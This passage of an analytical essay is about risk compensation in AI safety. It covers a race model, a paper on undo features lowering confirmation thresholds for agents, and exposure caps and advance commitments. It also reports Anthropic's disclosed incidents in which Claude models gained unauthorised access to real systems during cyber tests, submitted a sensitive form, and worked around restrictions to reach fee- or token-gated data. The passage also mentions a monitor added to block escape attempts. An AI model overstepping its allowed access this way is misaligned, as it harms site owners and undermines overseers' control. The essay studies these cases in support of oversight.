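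Suppose two companies split a prize worth 2 in proportion to their intensity, meaning how far each pushes its system. The chance of avoiding a disaster is exp(−total intensity/S), where S is again safety effort. Each company also values avoiding the disaster at 1, whatever its share of the prize, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The table shows what happens when each company does the best it can given what the other does, and when a rule holds both at their old intensity.

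| Safety effort S | Each company's intensity | Chance of avoiding disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 8, with a rule against going further | 1 | 0.78 | 1.56 |

Doubling the safety effort achieves nothing, so the offset is 1. In Trammell's original model, the agent benefited from the extra risk, but here each company doubles its intensity only to keep its half of the prize. A company that kept its intensity at 1 while its rival raised its to 2 would get a third of the prize, and its expected payoff would fall to 1.15. Both companies would gain from a rule that bound them both.

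The example exaggerates because the prize has a fixed size. More capable systems can also bring new benefits, which would give the companies something in return for the risk. But the example shows how a race can remove the natural limit on risk-taking, since a company with no rival could win the whole prize at almost no intensity.

### Cheap undo and weaker checks

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) worry about a safeguard that works after a mistake. Before an AI agent acts for someone, software can check whether the action follows fixed rules, such as a spending limit, and estimate whether the user wanted it. The estimate is never certain, so the developer has to decide how confident the system must be before it acts without asking. If the threshold is high, the system asks for confirmation very often, and users may start approving requests without reading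 them.

Software can also pair each step with another that reverses it, such as cancelling a pending payment. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that if this automatic undo is reliable and uses few resources, developers may lower the threshold and let the agent guess more often. The developer then has a product that interrupts people less, while others bear much of the burden and risk of constant reversals.

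Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes a day, and one of them is irreversible, such as sending private documents to the wrong company. Automatic undo fixes the other nine. If the developer then lowers the threshold until the agent makes 40 mistakes a day, undo fixes 36 and leaves 4. Lasting mistakes have fallen from 10 a day to 4, but they would have fallen to 1 at the old threshold, so the offset is 0.33. Irreversible mistakes, however, have risen from 1 a day to 4. The people whose documents leak are like the pedestrians in the seat belt example, because undo doesn't protect them and the lower threshold harms them.

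A developer could avoid this by lowering the threshold only for actions that software can undo. Bhatia and Neuman similarly recommend basing the required confidence mainly on how reversible the action is. This works only if the developer can tell which actions software can undo, such as deleting a record, and which it can't, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

Bhatia and Neuman call the effect a hypothesis and say they haven't measured it in working systems. Developers could test it fairly easily by recording the threshold and the number of confirmation requests and mistakes before and after they add an undo feature.

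Their remedy is to permanently record every undo against the agent that caused it, even if no harm remains, which would lower other systems' trust in that agent. They compare this to aviation, where safety programmes record near misses to make the next one less likely. But aviation programmes often protect people who report their own mistakes, because a pilot who expects punishment may not report them. A penalty for each undo could tempt a developer to leave a small mistake in place. The record would work better if the system created it automatically and included mistakes that nobody reversed.

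### Anthropic cuts off the internet

People can also become stricter when a safeguard fails. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had removed the usual safeguards against hacking so that the tests would show what the models could do. The test environment should have had no internet connection, but somebody had configured it wrongly.

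Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Trust that the environment would contain any trouble could explain this, but so could a wish to save time or money. The company paused its cybersecurity tests and some training, then resumed most of this work after adding new protections, including a monitor that blocks attempts to escape.

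Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less serious cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company judged the harm minimal. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the cut covers all internal evaluations and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

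This shows that developers don't always drift towards danger and can give up something useful after a warning, but it doesn't show that they keep the full benefit of a new safeguard. A driver who slows down after a near miss may speed up again when the car gets better brakes. Anthropic's choices when it restores web access will be more informative, because it could then bring back the old tests with better protection or allow riskier ones. In August, it showed some of the caution one would hope for then by keeping some high-risk training tasks paused until people could review them by hand, even after it had a new monitor.

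### Caps, records and advance commitments

Rasmussen doubted that wider margins were the best remedy, because he expected people to adapt to them. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. He thought working close to a known boundary could be safer than requiring a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. This is good advice when people can practise in a simulator or recover from a mistake, but it is much less useful when the first mistake may be a catastrophe or when nobody knows exactly where the boundary is.

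A cap on exposure limits how much of an activity people can add after it becomes safer. Suppose a company runs 1,000 risky agent tasks a week, and a new filter cuts the harm from each by 90%. If the company increases to 10,000 tasks, total harm returns to its old level. If a cap holds it to 2,000, total harm is still 80% lower than before. The cap works even if managers trust the filter too much, and it limits the damage if the filter fails unnoticed. But it also stops useful work, so it makes most sense where mistakes are irreversible.

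Near-miss records can reveal drift before an accident does, but only if someone examines them. For an AI agent, a near miss could be a dangerous action that a filter blocked or a mistake that software reversed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of others in which Claude had internet access. In August, staff preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, found the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Staff could discover the January incident because the company had kept the transcripts, but nobody had noticed it for seven months.

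The remaining option is to decide, before introducing a safeguard, what it may be used to justify. A company might write that a new monitor allows it to resume its old tests, but not to give agents access to customers' bank accounts or to reduce human review. This prevents managers from using the same safeguard to justify a faster release, then wider access, then fewer inspectors.

A company can use up each improvement in safety if its policy allows any release below a stated risk, but not if the policy sets a fixed list of the powers an agent may have. Managers can still rewrite the list under pressure, as Rasmussen would expect. Requiring approval from someone outside the project, who gains nothing from an earlier release, would make that harder.
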